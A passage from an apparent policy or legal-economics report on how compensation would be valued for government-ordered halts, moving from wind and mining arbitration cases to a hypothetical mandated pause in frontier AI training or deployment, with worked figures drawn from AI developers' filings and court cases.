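A three-year delay reduced the value of the project by about 2 per cent on the earlier date and by 15 to 19 per cent on the later date. The first figure looks too low, because moving every payment back three years at a discount rate of 10 per cent would reduce the value by a quarter. Even the reduction on the later date is small compared with the whole claim, nearly all of which came from losing the contract.

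Canada argued that the project had always been worthless because Windstream could not have finished it before the contract's deadlines. It also objected, fairly, that Windstream had not valued a shorter moratorium. Windstream had treated its project as a total loss, so the tribunal would have had no figure to use if it had blamed the province for only part of the delay.

### How the tribunal reached CAD 25 million

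The tribunal rejected the discounted cash flows because the project was at an early stage. It relied instead on sales of other early-stage offshore wind projects, and took most of the evidence from an expert whom Canada had hired. Seven such projects had sold for between €0.01 million and about €0.1 million per megawatt. The average was €0.06 million and the median €0.08 million, so the tribunal chose the midpoint:

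| Step | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| 300 MW at €0.07m per MW | €21.0m |
| Converted on the date of the award | CAD 31.2m |
| Less the security deposit, which Windstream could still get back | CAD 6.0m |
| Compensation | CAD 25.2m |

As a check, the tribunal estimated Windstream's sunk costs at CAD 8 million to 10 million. It accepted that a developer normally sells a project for more than it has spent.

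The tribunal's only deduction for the halt being supposedly temporary was the deposit. The contract was still formally in force in 2016 and the parties could have revived it, but the tribunal gave it no value because they had not done so in more than five years. This is a sensible way to treat a theoretical chance of restarting. It also means the award compensated Windstream for an almost total loss, although the tribunal had found no expropriation.

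Ontario paid the award in full, according to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA*. The moratorium continued, and in February 2020 the authority's successor terminated the contract. Windstream started a second arbitration that December, arguing that its investment had first been damaged and was now destroyed. It asked for between CAD 291 million and CAD 333 million.

In April 2026 the second tribunal awarded Windstream nothing. The extracts in Transnational Dispute Management's *Windstream Energy LLC USA v The Government of Canada* (2026) show that the tribunal held both sides to the first tribunal's findings of fact, and found neither expropriation nor new unfair treatment. Each side had to pay its own costs.

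Paying Windstream for the contract's termination would also have risked compensating the same loss twice, because the first tribunal had already treated the contract as worthless in its calculation. An owner that claims during a halt should therefore ask the tribunal to state which later losses the award covers. If the tribunal assumes that the project will never restart, the owner will probably receive no further compensation.

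### Paying for delay by formula

Germany has avoided some of these arguments by fixing in advance the compensation for a delay. In the early 2010s, grid operators were years late with several cables to offshore wind farms. Since 2012, section 17e of the German Energy Industry Act has entitled the owner of a finished wind farm to compensation if the grid connection is late.

Under the basic rule, the owner receives 90 per cent of the supported price for the electricity it could have sold, starting on the 91st day after the binding completion date. A comparable wind farm's output determines the quantity. If the grid operator deliberately caused the delay, the owner gets the full amount from the first day.

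Suppose a wind farm would have produced 4,000 MWh a day at a supported price of €150 per MWh. If the cable is 200 days late, the owner loses €120 million in sales. The first 90 days are not compensated, so the owner receives €135 per MWh for 110 days, or €59 million, about half of the lost sales. After a delay of 400 days, it would receive about 70 per cent, because the 90 uncompensated days would be a smaller share of the delay.

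The Act also deals with two problems that valuers face in other halts. An owner that has built the foundations and the substation still counts as ready if it holds back the turbines to limit the damage, so it can prove its claim without finishing a wind farm that would sit unused. An owner that takes the compensation loses an equal period of support later, which prevents it from collecting the same subsidised income twice.

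This formula works because the law sets the price and output can be estimated from other wind farms. It leaves out lost customers because a supported wind farm can sell all its electricity as soon as it has a cable. A manufacturer whose buyers have switched to other suppliers would need a formula that includes those lost sales.

### The example project

At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the example project is worth €656 million on the day of the halt. If the state stops it for one year and nothing else changes, the owner pays the remaining construction costs and receives all the income one year later than planned. The project is then worth 656 / 1.1 = €596 million, so the delay costs the owner €60 million, plus standby costs.

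| What happens | Loss today |
| --- | --- |
| One-year delay | €60m |
| One-year delay, with €30m of standby costs at the end of the year | €87m |
| One-year delay, but the licence still ends on the original date | €107m |
| Two-year delay | €114m |
| Five-year delay | €249m |
| One-year delay, after which the plant earns €100m a year | €314m |

In the last row, rivals win customers during the year's halt, so the plant earns €100 million a year instead of €150 million. The delay itself accounts for only €60 million of the €314 million loss. A delay without lasting harm would have to last nearly seven years to cost as much. Each €10 million drop in yearly income adds about €51 million to the loss, almost as much as a second year of delay.

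The owner should therefore put most of its effort into proving the lasting harm. The length of the halt is usually easy to establish, but the state will argue that rivals would have caught up anyway. If competition would have cut the plant's income to €120 million a year even without the halt, the loss falls from €314 million to €146 million. Useful evidence includes contracts that customers signed with rivals during the halt and the owner's market share in places where it could keep selling. If the state stopped every producer in the market at once, the owner will find it much harder to show that rivals gained.

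These figures assume that everyone knows how long the halt will last. Suppose there is a four in five chance that it ends after a year, and a one in five chance that the state then makes it permanent. Leaving out standby costs, the loss is €60 million in the first case and €565 million in the second, which reflects the owner selling its equipment a year late. The expected loss is €161 million. A state that pays this sum on the first day overpays by €101 million if the plant restarts and underpays by €404 million if it does not.

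The state can avoid guessing how long the halt will last by paying compensation while it continues. Paying €66 million at the end of each year of the halt, plus standby costs, would cover the delay exactly. The €66 million is 10 per cent of the project's value, the return the owner misses by waiting. Lasting harm would still need a separate calculation after the restart, and a permanent closure would need a final payment.

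Without such payments, an open-ended halt can turn into a closure even if the state never orders one. If standby costs are €30 million a year, the owner is better off selling the equipment for €100 million once the chance of a restart in the coming year falls below about 7 per cent. The state might then argue that the owner, not the state, ended the project. The owner would need to show what it knew about the chance of a restart when it sold, so it should repeatedly ask the authority in writing when the halt will end.

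## Choosing a measure for a mandated pause in frontier AI

No government seems to have paid an AI developer for stopping its work, so the energy and mining cases are the best guide to what a developer could claim after a mandated pause. If some law entitled the developer to payment, the sum would depend first on what the government stopped. AI developers train new models by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips, often for months, and they deploy finished models by selling access to them. A developer could keep selling its finished models under a training ban but not under a deployment ban.

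The closest real example is a short deployment ban. On 12 June 2026 the US government told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to switch both models off for every customer to comply, while its other models stayed available. The company announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the order, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

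A valuer would look for the sales Anthropic lost in those 18 days, which may be far less than the two models would have earned. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.28 billion, or about $90 million a day. (An S-1 is the document a company files before selling shares to the American public.) Suppose the two models would have brought in a third of that daily revenue, or $540 million over the 18 days. If customers moved four-fifths of this spending to older Claude models, Anthropic lost only $108 million in sales.

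### What a pause would waste

Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, and $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers. A six-month training ban could therefore have affected up to $9.7 billion, but much of that money would not have been wasted.

| Spending | After a training ban | What the developer could claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interrupted training run | The developer can save the half-trained model and resume later | Work it has to repeat, or the whole run if the model is out of date by then |
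| Chips | They can serve customers, or the owner can rent them out or sell them | The difference in value between the old use and the new one |
| Staff | They can improve existing products or work on safety | Pay for specialists with nothing useful to do |
| Cloud contracts | Minimum payments continue | Payments for capacity the developer cannot use, sublet or cancel |
| Completed research | The knowledge remains | Usually nothing, unless the ban is permanent |

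The length of the ban matters most for the interrupted run. Suppose a training run will cost $1 billion and is 60 per cent complete. Developers save copies of the model during training, so after a three-month ban the company could continue from almost where it stopped. After a two-year ban, better training methods might have made the saved copy useless, in which case the company would have wasted $600 million. The state could reply that if the ban also covered research, nobody would have found those better methods.

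Chips are easier to reuse than a half-built reactor. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that developers slow down by moving computing capacity away from the research that makes models more capable. In their illustration, a company cuts this research from 64 to 19 per cent of its capacity and raises the share used to serve customers from 19 to 51 per cent. About 70 per cent of the capacity taken from research therefore earns money, and most of the rest goes to safety work.

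The extra capacity would probably earn much less per chip than the capacity already serving customers. If Anthropic had moved all its research computing to customers in early 2026, it would have had about five times as much to sell, and it could hardly have sold it all at the same prices. A valuer should therefore credit the developer with the market rent for the spare chips, rather than assume that each would earn as much as a chip serving customers did before the pause.

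Some developers own few chips. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, reports that OpenAI had no debt and spent just $46 million on equipment and buildings in a quarter. Its suppliers own most of the hardware, so they would hold most of any claim for idle chips. OpenAI's spending plans grew from $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. These plans don't measure its loss, because a company does not lose money that it has not spent and does not have to spend.

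### Minimum payments under cloud contracts

Kahn puts Anthropic's cloud commitments at $475 billion or more, and at up to $750 billion with leased chips. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives $417 billion and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives about $800 billion. All three draw on the same filing, so the totals presumably differ because the leases were counted differently.

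An earlier draft of the filing described planned spending by Anthropic of at least $518 billion over a decade, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), which relies on reports by Reuters. About 80 per cent of that spending was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of usage.

A pause wastes only the capacity that the developer cannot use while it lasts, so a claim for the whole $518 billion would be far too high. The draft implies payments averaging about $52 billion a year, of which $41 billion is fixed. Suppose 64 per cent of the capacity covered by the fixed payments goes to research that a training ban would stop, as in Larsen and Dean's illustration, and the developer recovers half the cost of that share by serving more customers or subletting. A one-year ban would then waste about $13 billion. The true figure would depend on the year, since payments rise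 as new data centres open.

Contracts that the developer can cancel add less to its unavoidable costs. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) describes payments of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), so the unavoidable payments are about $3.75 billion.

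If Anthropic kept paying for its chips through a one-year training ban and left them idle, it would spend $15 billion, and the state would object to covering $11.25 billion of that. Anthropic could answer that it would need the same chips when the ban ended and might not get them back if it gave them up. This would be a good answer if the ban had a fixed end date a few months away, but a poor one if the ban were open-ended.

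The valuer should also check what happens under each contract if a government forbids the work. Some contracts excuse the customer from paying in that case. The cloud company then bears the loss and might have its own claim, and the state should not pay both the customer and the cloud company for the same idle building.

### Did the state encourage the spending?

To claim for a frustrated investment in Germany, an owner must also have relied on a law, as the nuclear companies relied on the 2010 extension. AI developers don't seem to have a comparable law. The White House issued an executive order on promoting AI innovation and security in June 2026, but a general policy of support is not a promise of several years of unrestricted training. The Federal Constitutional Court refused to protect money that the utilities spent relying on a coalition agreement, even though that agreement was much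 more specific than the executive order.

Public warnings further weaken the developers' position. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support efforts to pace automated AI development. After the June order against Anthropic, Fortune (2026) quoted the cloud analyst David Linthicum, who argued that anyone betting on these companies should have expected the government to intervene.

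The companies have also asked for regulation. OpenAI proposed federal rules in June 2026, which Khan (2026) examines in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Anthropic wrote in its statement on the June order that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. A state's lawyers would quote both OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's statement.

This argument has limits. A company can support a licensing law and still expect compensation if the government halts its work arbitrarily. Anthropic asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and complained that the order met none of these conditions. A letter from employees does not commit their employer, and a warning made in 2026 does not show that a contract signed in 2024 was reckless.

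A developer would have a stronger claim if the government had encouraged its specific project. For example, a government might have leased it land for a data centre on the condition that it train frontier models there. The developer could then claim the money it committed between signing the lease and learning of the pause, minus any subsidy it had received for the same work.

### Compute quotas as production allowances

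No AI developer holds a production right like the electricity volumes allotted to the German reactors. Most proposals for limiting AI would not create one either, because they set ceilings, and a ceiling on the size of training runs does not entitle anyone to smaller runs. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in a training run and track AI chips to enforce the limit.

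Larsen and Dean's plan is closer to a quota. It would let a company use a set share, such as 15 per cent, of its computing capacity to make its models more capable. But the permitted amount would grow whenever the company bought more chips, so the company would have no fixed quantity left over if the state later ordered a complete halt.

A licence could create a fixed quantity of production rights. Suppose a law allows a developer ten units of training over five years, each unit being a fixed number of operations, and the state halts all training after the developer has used four. If several developers trade these units at $500 million each, the six unused units are worth $3 billion, and nobody has to forecast what the next model would have earned. If the units are not tradable, their price has to be based on expected profits, and the quota helps only by limiting the number of units to be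 valued.

The reason for granting the quota would matter as much as its size. A developer that gave up a right to train without limit in exchange for its ten units would have a strong claim, like RWE in 2002, but one that received them free of charge would probably have none, like RWE in 2010.

Legislators can also rule out a compensation claim in advance. When the US Congress created tradable allowances for sulphur dioxide emissions in 1990, it wrote into the Clean Air Act that an allowance is not a property right. A similar sentence in a compute law would probably defeat an American claim for unused units.

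A megawatt-hour is the same product every year, but the same number of training operations should produce a better model later because training methods improve. A developer that could keep its unused training quota through a pause might therefore lose little or nothing. It would lose all of it if the licence still expired on its original date, which is roughly what happened to RWE's volumes under the fixed closing dates.

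### Profits from existing models

A deployment ban stops products that already have customers, prices and accounts. A claim for lost profits on these products looks more like the solar plant claim in *Eiser* than any other profit claim a developer could make. In *Eiser*, a short operating record was enough for the tribunal to use discounted cash flows.

Contracts would support only part of the claim. According to Kahn, most of Anthropic's revenue depends on usage, and many customers can leave with little or no notice. The company had about $10.8 billion in contracted future revenue in June 2026. According to Mowshowitz, revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, and at that rate the contracted amount equals less than two months of sales.

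The choice of profit margin makes an even larger difference. Mowshowitz cites an adjusted operating margin for Anthropic of 11 per cent in the third quarter, or about $1.8 billion. But a company forced to withdraw its products for three months still pays its researchers and most of its other bills. It saves mainly the computing needed to serve customers, which cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of the year. On that basis, a three-month ban on all its products would have cost Anthropic about $14 billion, nearly eight times its operating profit. If its cloud contracts required it to pay for the unused capacity, it would have lost more. For a permanent ban, the 11 per cent margin is the better starting point, because the wage bill eventually ends, as it does at a closed reactor.

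### Profits from models that do not exist yet

Under a training ban, a developer keeps selling its existing models and may even earn more for a while. Anthropic spent 60 per cent of its revenue on research computing in the first half of 2026. If the state stopped every developer at once, none of them would need such spending to keep up with the others. A valuer would have to subtract any savings from the claim, though long cloud contracts would limit those savings.

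The damage would come later, when the developer could not offer a new model. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as describing a business built around using AI to develop better AI, and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If that reading is right, the filing is useful evidence that training is essential to the business. But the warning is about rivals that continue to develop their models. A ban that covered all of them would remove much of the harm, whereas a ban in one country would leave foreign developers free to overtake the company.

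Future profits from an unbuilt model are hard to estimate for most of the same reasons as profits from an unbuilt mine. Nobody knows how capable the model will be, what customers will pay for it or how soon a better one will replace it. Unlike Bear Creek, the silver company that had never shown its mine could make money, a developer can point to earlier models that it trained and sold. The reliability of forecasts based on that record is a separate problem, and so is using company valuations instead of forecasts.

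The developer would also have to show that it could lawfully have released the model. If safety rules would have kept it off the market, the ban on training caused no lost sales. A developer whose model had never gone through safety tests would face the same difficulty as the quarry investors in *Bilcon*, who could not show that a fair assessment would have approved their project.

### Claims in American courts

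The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires just compensation, usually fair market value, when the government takes private property. A developer would first have to show that a pause was a taking, and the closest precedent goes against the developer. In 1942 the government shut non-essential gold mines to free workers and equipment for the war. The Supreme Court held in *Central Eureka Mining* (1958) that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had neither occupied nor used the mines. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court also declined to treat a 32-month building moratorium as an automatic taking. Judges instead weigh the economic harm, the nature of the measure and the investor's reasonable expectations, so the public warnings about AI would count here too.

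The claim would be far stronger if the government used the chips itself. For a temporary taking, the owner can claim the property's rental value. In *Kimball Laundry* (1949), the Supreme Court also allowed compensation for the customers a laundry company lost while the army ran its plant during the war. At the SpaceX contract price, taking over the contracted capacity for six months would cost $7.5 billion, which SpaceX and Anthropic would have to divide according to what each had lost.

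### Claims in Germany and the European Union

A German training ban would probably count as a limit on property, since the developer would keep its chips. Under the rules from the nuclear case, the developer could not claim expected profits, but it could claim wasted investments if it had a law to rely on when it made them. Among companies, the German property guarantee protects only those from Germany and other EU states, so an American developer without a European subsidiary might have no claim.

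If the European Union imposed the pause, the developer would have to sue the Union instead. The EU's Court of Justice held in *FIAMM* (2008) that the Union is not liable for the harm its lawful legislation causes. The developer would therefore have to prove a serious breach of EU law. A member state that chose to pay anyway would need to consider the state aid rules, as Germany did with RWE.

### Claims under investment treaties

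Anthropic and OpenAI could not bring a treaty claim over an American pause, just as RWE could not bring one against Germany. Foreign shareholders in either developer might be able to. For example, a Singaporean fund with shares in an American developer could try to bring a claim under the United States' trade agreement with Singapore, which allows investor claims. An American developer with a data centre abroad might also have a claim against the host country, if that country has a suitable treaty with the United States. Selling access to a model there over the internet would probably not count as an investment on its own.

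If the claim got that far, the tribunal could award full reparation, including lost profits. This route is the most generous of the three, but many treaties exempt measures that a state considers necessary for its essential security. A government that paused AI because it feared attacks on its infrastructure, or the loss of control over AI systems, would rely on such a clause if the treaty had one.

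*Huawei v. Sweden* may show how a tribunal values losses when a state restricts technology on security grounds. When Sweden auctioned licences for 5G networks, it prohibited bidders from using equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, in those networks. It also required them to remove Huawei equipment from their older networks by 2025. In its request for arbitration, Huawei argued that Sweden had to compensate it for all its losses. UNCTAD lists the claim at 5.2 billion Swedish kronor, or about $569 million. The Jakarta Post (2022) cites a report by the Swedish broadcaster SVT that this was an initial sum and could rise considerably.

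ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) records a hearing from 25 November to 5 December 2024, and UNCTAD lists the case as pending. If Huawei wins, the tribunal will have to separate sales to existing customers from sales in a network that Sweden was about to build. This resembles the division between finished and future AI models. An important difference is that Huawei alleges Sweden treated it worse than domestic companies. An AI pause that applied to every developer would give a foreign investor less reason to make that complaint.

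### How well each measure could be pressed

Taking the evidence and the legal routes together, a developer's options rank roughly as follows:

1. **Unavoidable costs during the pause.** The developer can prove these with contracts and invoices, and they arise under both kinds of ban. The main disputes would concern what it could have cancelled or put to other use. Under German law, the claim would also need a reason for reliance that AI developers seem to lack at present.
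2. **Lost profits on existing models.** The sums are larger and the sales records are real, but the claim depends on a deployment ban. A short ban is easier to value than a long one, since last month's sales are decent evidence of next month's.
3. **Lost profits on future models.** This could produce the largest claim of all. It would also face the objections that defeated most of the claims for unbuilt mines and quarries, and a general ban would weaken the argument that rivals had gained.
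4. **Unused production rights.** These come last only because no developer has any. If a law granted tradable training quotas in return for some concession, they would probably move to the top of the list.

A developer can combine the first two after a deployment ban, provided it does not count the same money twice. If the valuer has calculated lost profits without deducting the fixed cloud payments, the total already includes those payments.

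### Paying developers to stop

A government might prefer to offer money rather than wait for a lawsuit. No detailed scheme for paying AI developers to stop seems to have gained much support. Existing plans are meant to keep developers' losses small instead. Larsen and Dean would let developers sell capacity they no longer use for research, and the 2025 draft agreement would keep current AI applications available.

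Buying the chips would be the simplest payment to value. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives a price of $40,000 for an H100 AI chip. At that price, a hundred thousand would cost $4 billion, and used ones should be cheaper. But owners would offer their oldest chips first and could spend the money on new ones, so a purchase scheme would do little without limits on new sales.

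The case for paying resembles the case for the German coal deals. A developer that accepts a settlement can give up its right to sue, hand over records and help inspectors check that training has stopped. A government that feared an imminent danger might think it worth several billion dollars to avoid months of litigation over whether the ban was valid.

Critics of a slowdown worry, with good reason, that it could entrench the largest AI companies while smaller ones are still trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). Compensation based on past spending would make this worse. The leading companies have spent the most, so they would receive the most public money in addition to protection from competitors.

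A promise to repay costs could also lead developers to rush to order chips before a pause, so the government would need an early cutoff date, as in the German rules on wasted investments. It would still have to explain to voters why it was paying companies to stop something it considered dangerous. American politics has recently moved in the other direction, with President Trump hinting in July 2026 that AI companies might make some kind of contribution to the public (Chow, 2026, *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation*).

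A developer that stops by choice has no claim. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. No government ordered this, so no state measure caused the loss. The delay could also reduce a later claim. If a government had banned training in December, Anthropic could not have attributed the delay to the ban for the weeks it had already decided to wait.

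Informal pressure falls between an order and a free choice. If an official calls a developer and asks it to stop, the developer should ask for a written order before stopping. EnBW lost its claim because it never challenged the moratorium order, and a company with no order to challenge would be in a worse position.

### The example project

Suppose the example project is an AI model instead of a plant. The owner has spent €400 million, including chips it could sell for €100 million, and needs another €200 million to finish training. The model will bring in the same €1,500 million as the plant, but newer models will soon replace it, so the income arrives as €500 million at the end of years 2, 3 and 4. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the project is worth €949 million today.

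| What the state does | Loss today |
| --- | --- |
| Permanent ban, measured by costs | €300m |
| Permanent ban, measured by lost profits | €849m |
| One-year ban on every developer | €86m |
| One-year ban on this developer alone | €397m |

The first two figures assume that the owner sells its chips. If German law applied and no statute had encouraged the project, the owner might receive nothing, even though it had lost €300 million of its own money.

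The one-year figures differ because of competition. When every developer stops, the models that would have replaced this one also arrive a year late, so its developer earns the same income a year later. When only this developer stops, its rivals' newer models still arrive on time, so it loses a full year of sales. The loss from a national ban would fall between the two, depending on how close foreign developers were to serving the same customers.

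## Testing forecasts of AI revenue as evidence of loss

An AI developer claiming lost profits after a pause would have a clear advantage over the owners of the Reko Diq and Santa Ana deposits, because it already sells its product. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times its revenue in the same months of 2025. But a claim for a long halt depends on sales many years ahead, and most of the company's sales record is less than two years old.

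### What the accounts contain

Anthropic's figures below come from its prospectus. OpenAI's come from leaked audited accounts, as reported by 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI财务数据*.

| | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $16.3bn | $13.1bn |
| Revenue a year earlier | $1.2bn | $3.7bn |
| Operating loss | $0.7bn | $20.9bn |
| Net loss | $80.7bn | $38.5bn |

The large net losses are a poor guide to future cash. Anthropic's net loss includes a $72.4 billion accounting charge because notes that investors could convert into shares had become more valuable. OpenAI's accounts contain a similar charge of about $41.6 billion.

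Anthropic also reported an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion for the same six months, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. An owner would quote these figures, but the adjusted profit leaves out the shares that Anthropic gives its staff, which are a real cost because they reduce the existing owners' share of the company. The operating loss of $693 million is probably the fairest single measure. By that measure, Anthropic was close to breaking even, whereas OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it took in during 2025.

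### How the companies do on the tribunals' tests

Anthropic has a much larger operating record than the year-old solar plants in *Eiser*. Its contracts are weaker evidence because they cover less than two months of sales. Five customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of its revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it for users.

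A valuer would also have to remove some of the sales. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33.1 billion it earned by the end of September. The company would presumably have dropped these customers anyway, so it should not claim their future spending as a loss.

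Mowshowitz counts $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand before it listed its shares in November 2026, and the listing raised another $81 billion. Together these would cover about a quarter of its roughly $800 billion in computing commitments. Future revenue has to pay for the rest, so the claim that Anthropic can fund its plan depends partly on the revenue forecast it is meant to support.

A prospectus is decent evidence of a company's plan because the company wrote it before any dispute and can be liable to investors for false statements. It leans towards pessimism, though, because lawyers list every risk they can think of. A state would quote the warning in Anthropic's prospectus that "our losses will continue", but for that reason it is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI's spending plan grew by more than 40 per cent between February and July 2026, so a tribunal would have to ask which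 version its managers were actually using.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

OpenAI beat its internal 2025 revenue target of $10 billion by about 31 per cent. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, also reports that revenue exceeded the target. One good year helps a claimant, but a forecast that is off by about a third after one year could be off by far more after ten.

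Anthropic's sales were even harder to predict. In early March 2026 its revenue was running at more than $19 billion a year, up from $9 billion late in 2025, according to BingX's *Anthropic annual revenue races past $19 billion* (2026). Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the second quarter. Combined with the half-year total, this implies about $4.7 billion for the first quarter and $11.6 billion for the second. Two simple forecasts would have gone wrong in opposite directions:

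| Method | Forecast | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March's sales rate continues through the second and third quarters | $9.5bn | $28.4bn |
| Second-quarter growth repeats in the third quarter | $28.6bn | $16.8bn |

Using only the same figures, two experts could reach very different forecasts for the following year. If revenue keeps growing by 45 per cent a quarter, Anthropic's revenue will be $74 billion in the third quarter of 2027. If growth keeps slowing as sharply as it did between the second and third quarters of 2026, it will be about $20 billion.

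### What a share price proves

A developer could avoid this argument by pointing to what investors paid. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports that a funding round in May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026) reports that the company sold shares to the public six months later at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. As of June 2026, OpenAI's latest valuation was $852 billion. OpenAI had also been preparing to list, but Parekh's *AI* (2026) reported in October that people now expected it to do so in 2027.

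These prices are for the company itself, so they don't need the adjustments that the Strabag projects did. They still measure the wrong thing for most claims, because a buyer of Anthropic shares pays for current models, products not yet invented and cash in the bank. A pause would not affect the cash. If Anthropic had about $212 billion in cash after the listing, investors were valuing the business, excluding cash, at about $1.3 trillion.

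The share price was also unstable. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50, reached $114.99 and fell to around $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The fall from that peak cut the company's value by about $360 billion. The offering covered only about 5 per cent of the shares, so a small group of buyers set the price for the rest. A valuer could average the price over several weeks, much as the consultants in the RWE case averaged futures prices over two weeks.

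Share prices are also harder to interpret because they already reflect the chance of regulation. Suppose a company is worth $1,000 billion without a pause and $600 billion with one, and investors see a one in four chance of a pause. Its shares will then trade at a total value of about $900 billion. When the government announces the pause, the company's market value falls by $300 billion, although the company is worth $400 billion less than it would be without the pause.

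Whether the loss is $300 billion or $400 billion depends on the legal standard. Fair market value supports $300 billion, because a willing buyer would have paid $900 billion the day before the announcement. Under full reparation, the owner could claim $400 billion by arguing for a but-for scenario in which the pause never happens. The state would answer that current shareholders bought at a discount because they accepted the risk of a pause.

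A developer's share price can rise when it announces a delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent at the opening when it announced its training delay in November. At the listing valuation, that is a gain of about $105 billion. The rise would not prove that pauses are good for developers, although a government's lawyers could cite it against a claim for lost profits. Other news could also explain it. The essay announcing the delay called for rules that would bind Anthropic's rivals as well, and rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had spread over the weekend. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the delay left all current models on sale.

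### The losses Anthropic swore to

Courts have recently seen very large figures about AI developers in two cases. In one, Anthropic asked judges to stop a government measure. In the other, Elon Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up gains he considered wrongful. Neither case was a claim for compensation after a halt.

Anthropic's case began when the US government designated it a supply-chain risk in February and March 2026, after it refused to allow certain military uses of its Claude models. The government told federal agencies to stop using Claude and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the court that this could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the specific losses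 that other executives described:

| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Existing and expected Defense Department contracts | more than $150m a year |
| Future sales, after a partner switched to a rival model | more than $100m |
| Disrupted negotiations with financial institutions | about $180m |
| Paused contract | $15m |
| Contract cut from $10m to $5m | $5m |

These add up to about $450 million, even counting every disrupted negotiation as a lost sale. That is less than a quarter of $2 billion, the smallest sum that "multiple billions" could mean. Most of the total therefore came from an estimate of how many customers would leave. Rao said he had adjusted for how likely each customer was to read the government's order in the broadest way. The method is reasonable, but a damages tribunal would want to see the probabilities he used.

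In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the estimate as unrebutted evidence that Anthropic would suffer irreparable injury, one of the conditions for an injunction. The government had argued that the company's valuation had gone up. Judge Rita Lin replied that the increase reflected an earlier injunction, which had blocked the measures since March. Her reply would be useful to any developer whose revenue keeps growing during a dispute, because the developer has still suffered a loss if its sales would otherwise have grown faster.

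An appeals court in Washington was less persuaded when Anthropic challenged a parallel designation under another law. In April it refused to suspend that designation, partly because the precise amount of the harm was "not fully clear", according to WTOP's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026). The order, published by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), describes the company's interests as primarily financial. The court rejected the challenge altogether on 25 September, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

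An owner that follows the advice from the German moratorium cases and sues at once may weaken a later claim for damages. To get an injunction in an American court, it has to show that money could not repair the harm. Anthropic's head of public sector therefore called the effect on other sales "real but incalculable". If the company later sought damages, the state would quote those words against it. A safer statement would give a minimum loss, explain the calculation and add that further losses are hard to measure.

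### The OpenAI damages model

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years as a non-profit. He later sued, arguing that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. His expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, credited him with 50 to 75 per cent of the value of the non-profit, which owns a little more than a quarter of OpenAI's commercial business. The Washington Examiner's *Judge to weigh $135 billion damages theory in Musk lawsuit against OpenAI* puts the result at $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion, plus $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion for Microsoft's gains. Musk asked for the money to go to the non-profit, not to himself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

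Wazzan based the percentage on Musk's share of the early funding, the stake the founders had proposed for him in 2017, his stake in his own AI company xAI, and his contributions other than money. OpenAI objected that this was not an accepted method. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the jury hear the evidence anyway. She wrote in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) that valuing Silicon Valley start-ups involves unusual factors, and that the complaint about hand-picked factors affected the weight of the evidence, not whether the jury could hear it. She left the possible double counting until after the trial.

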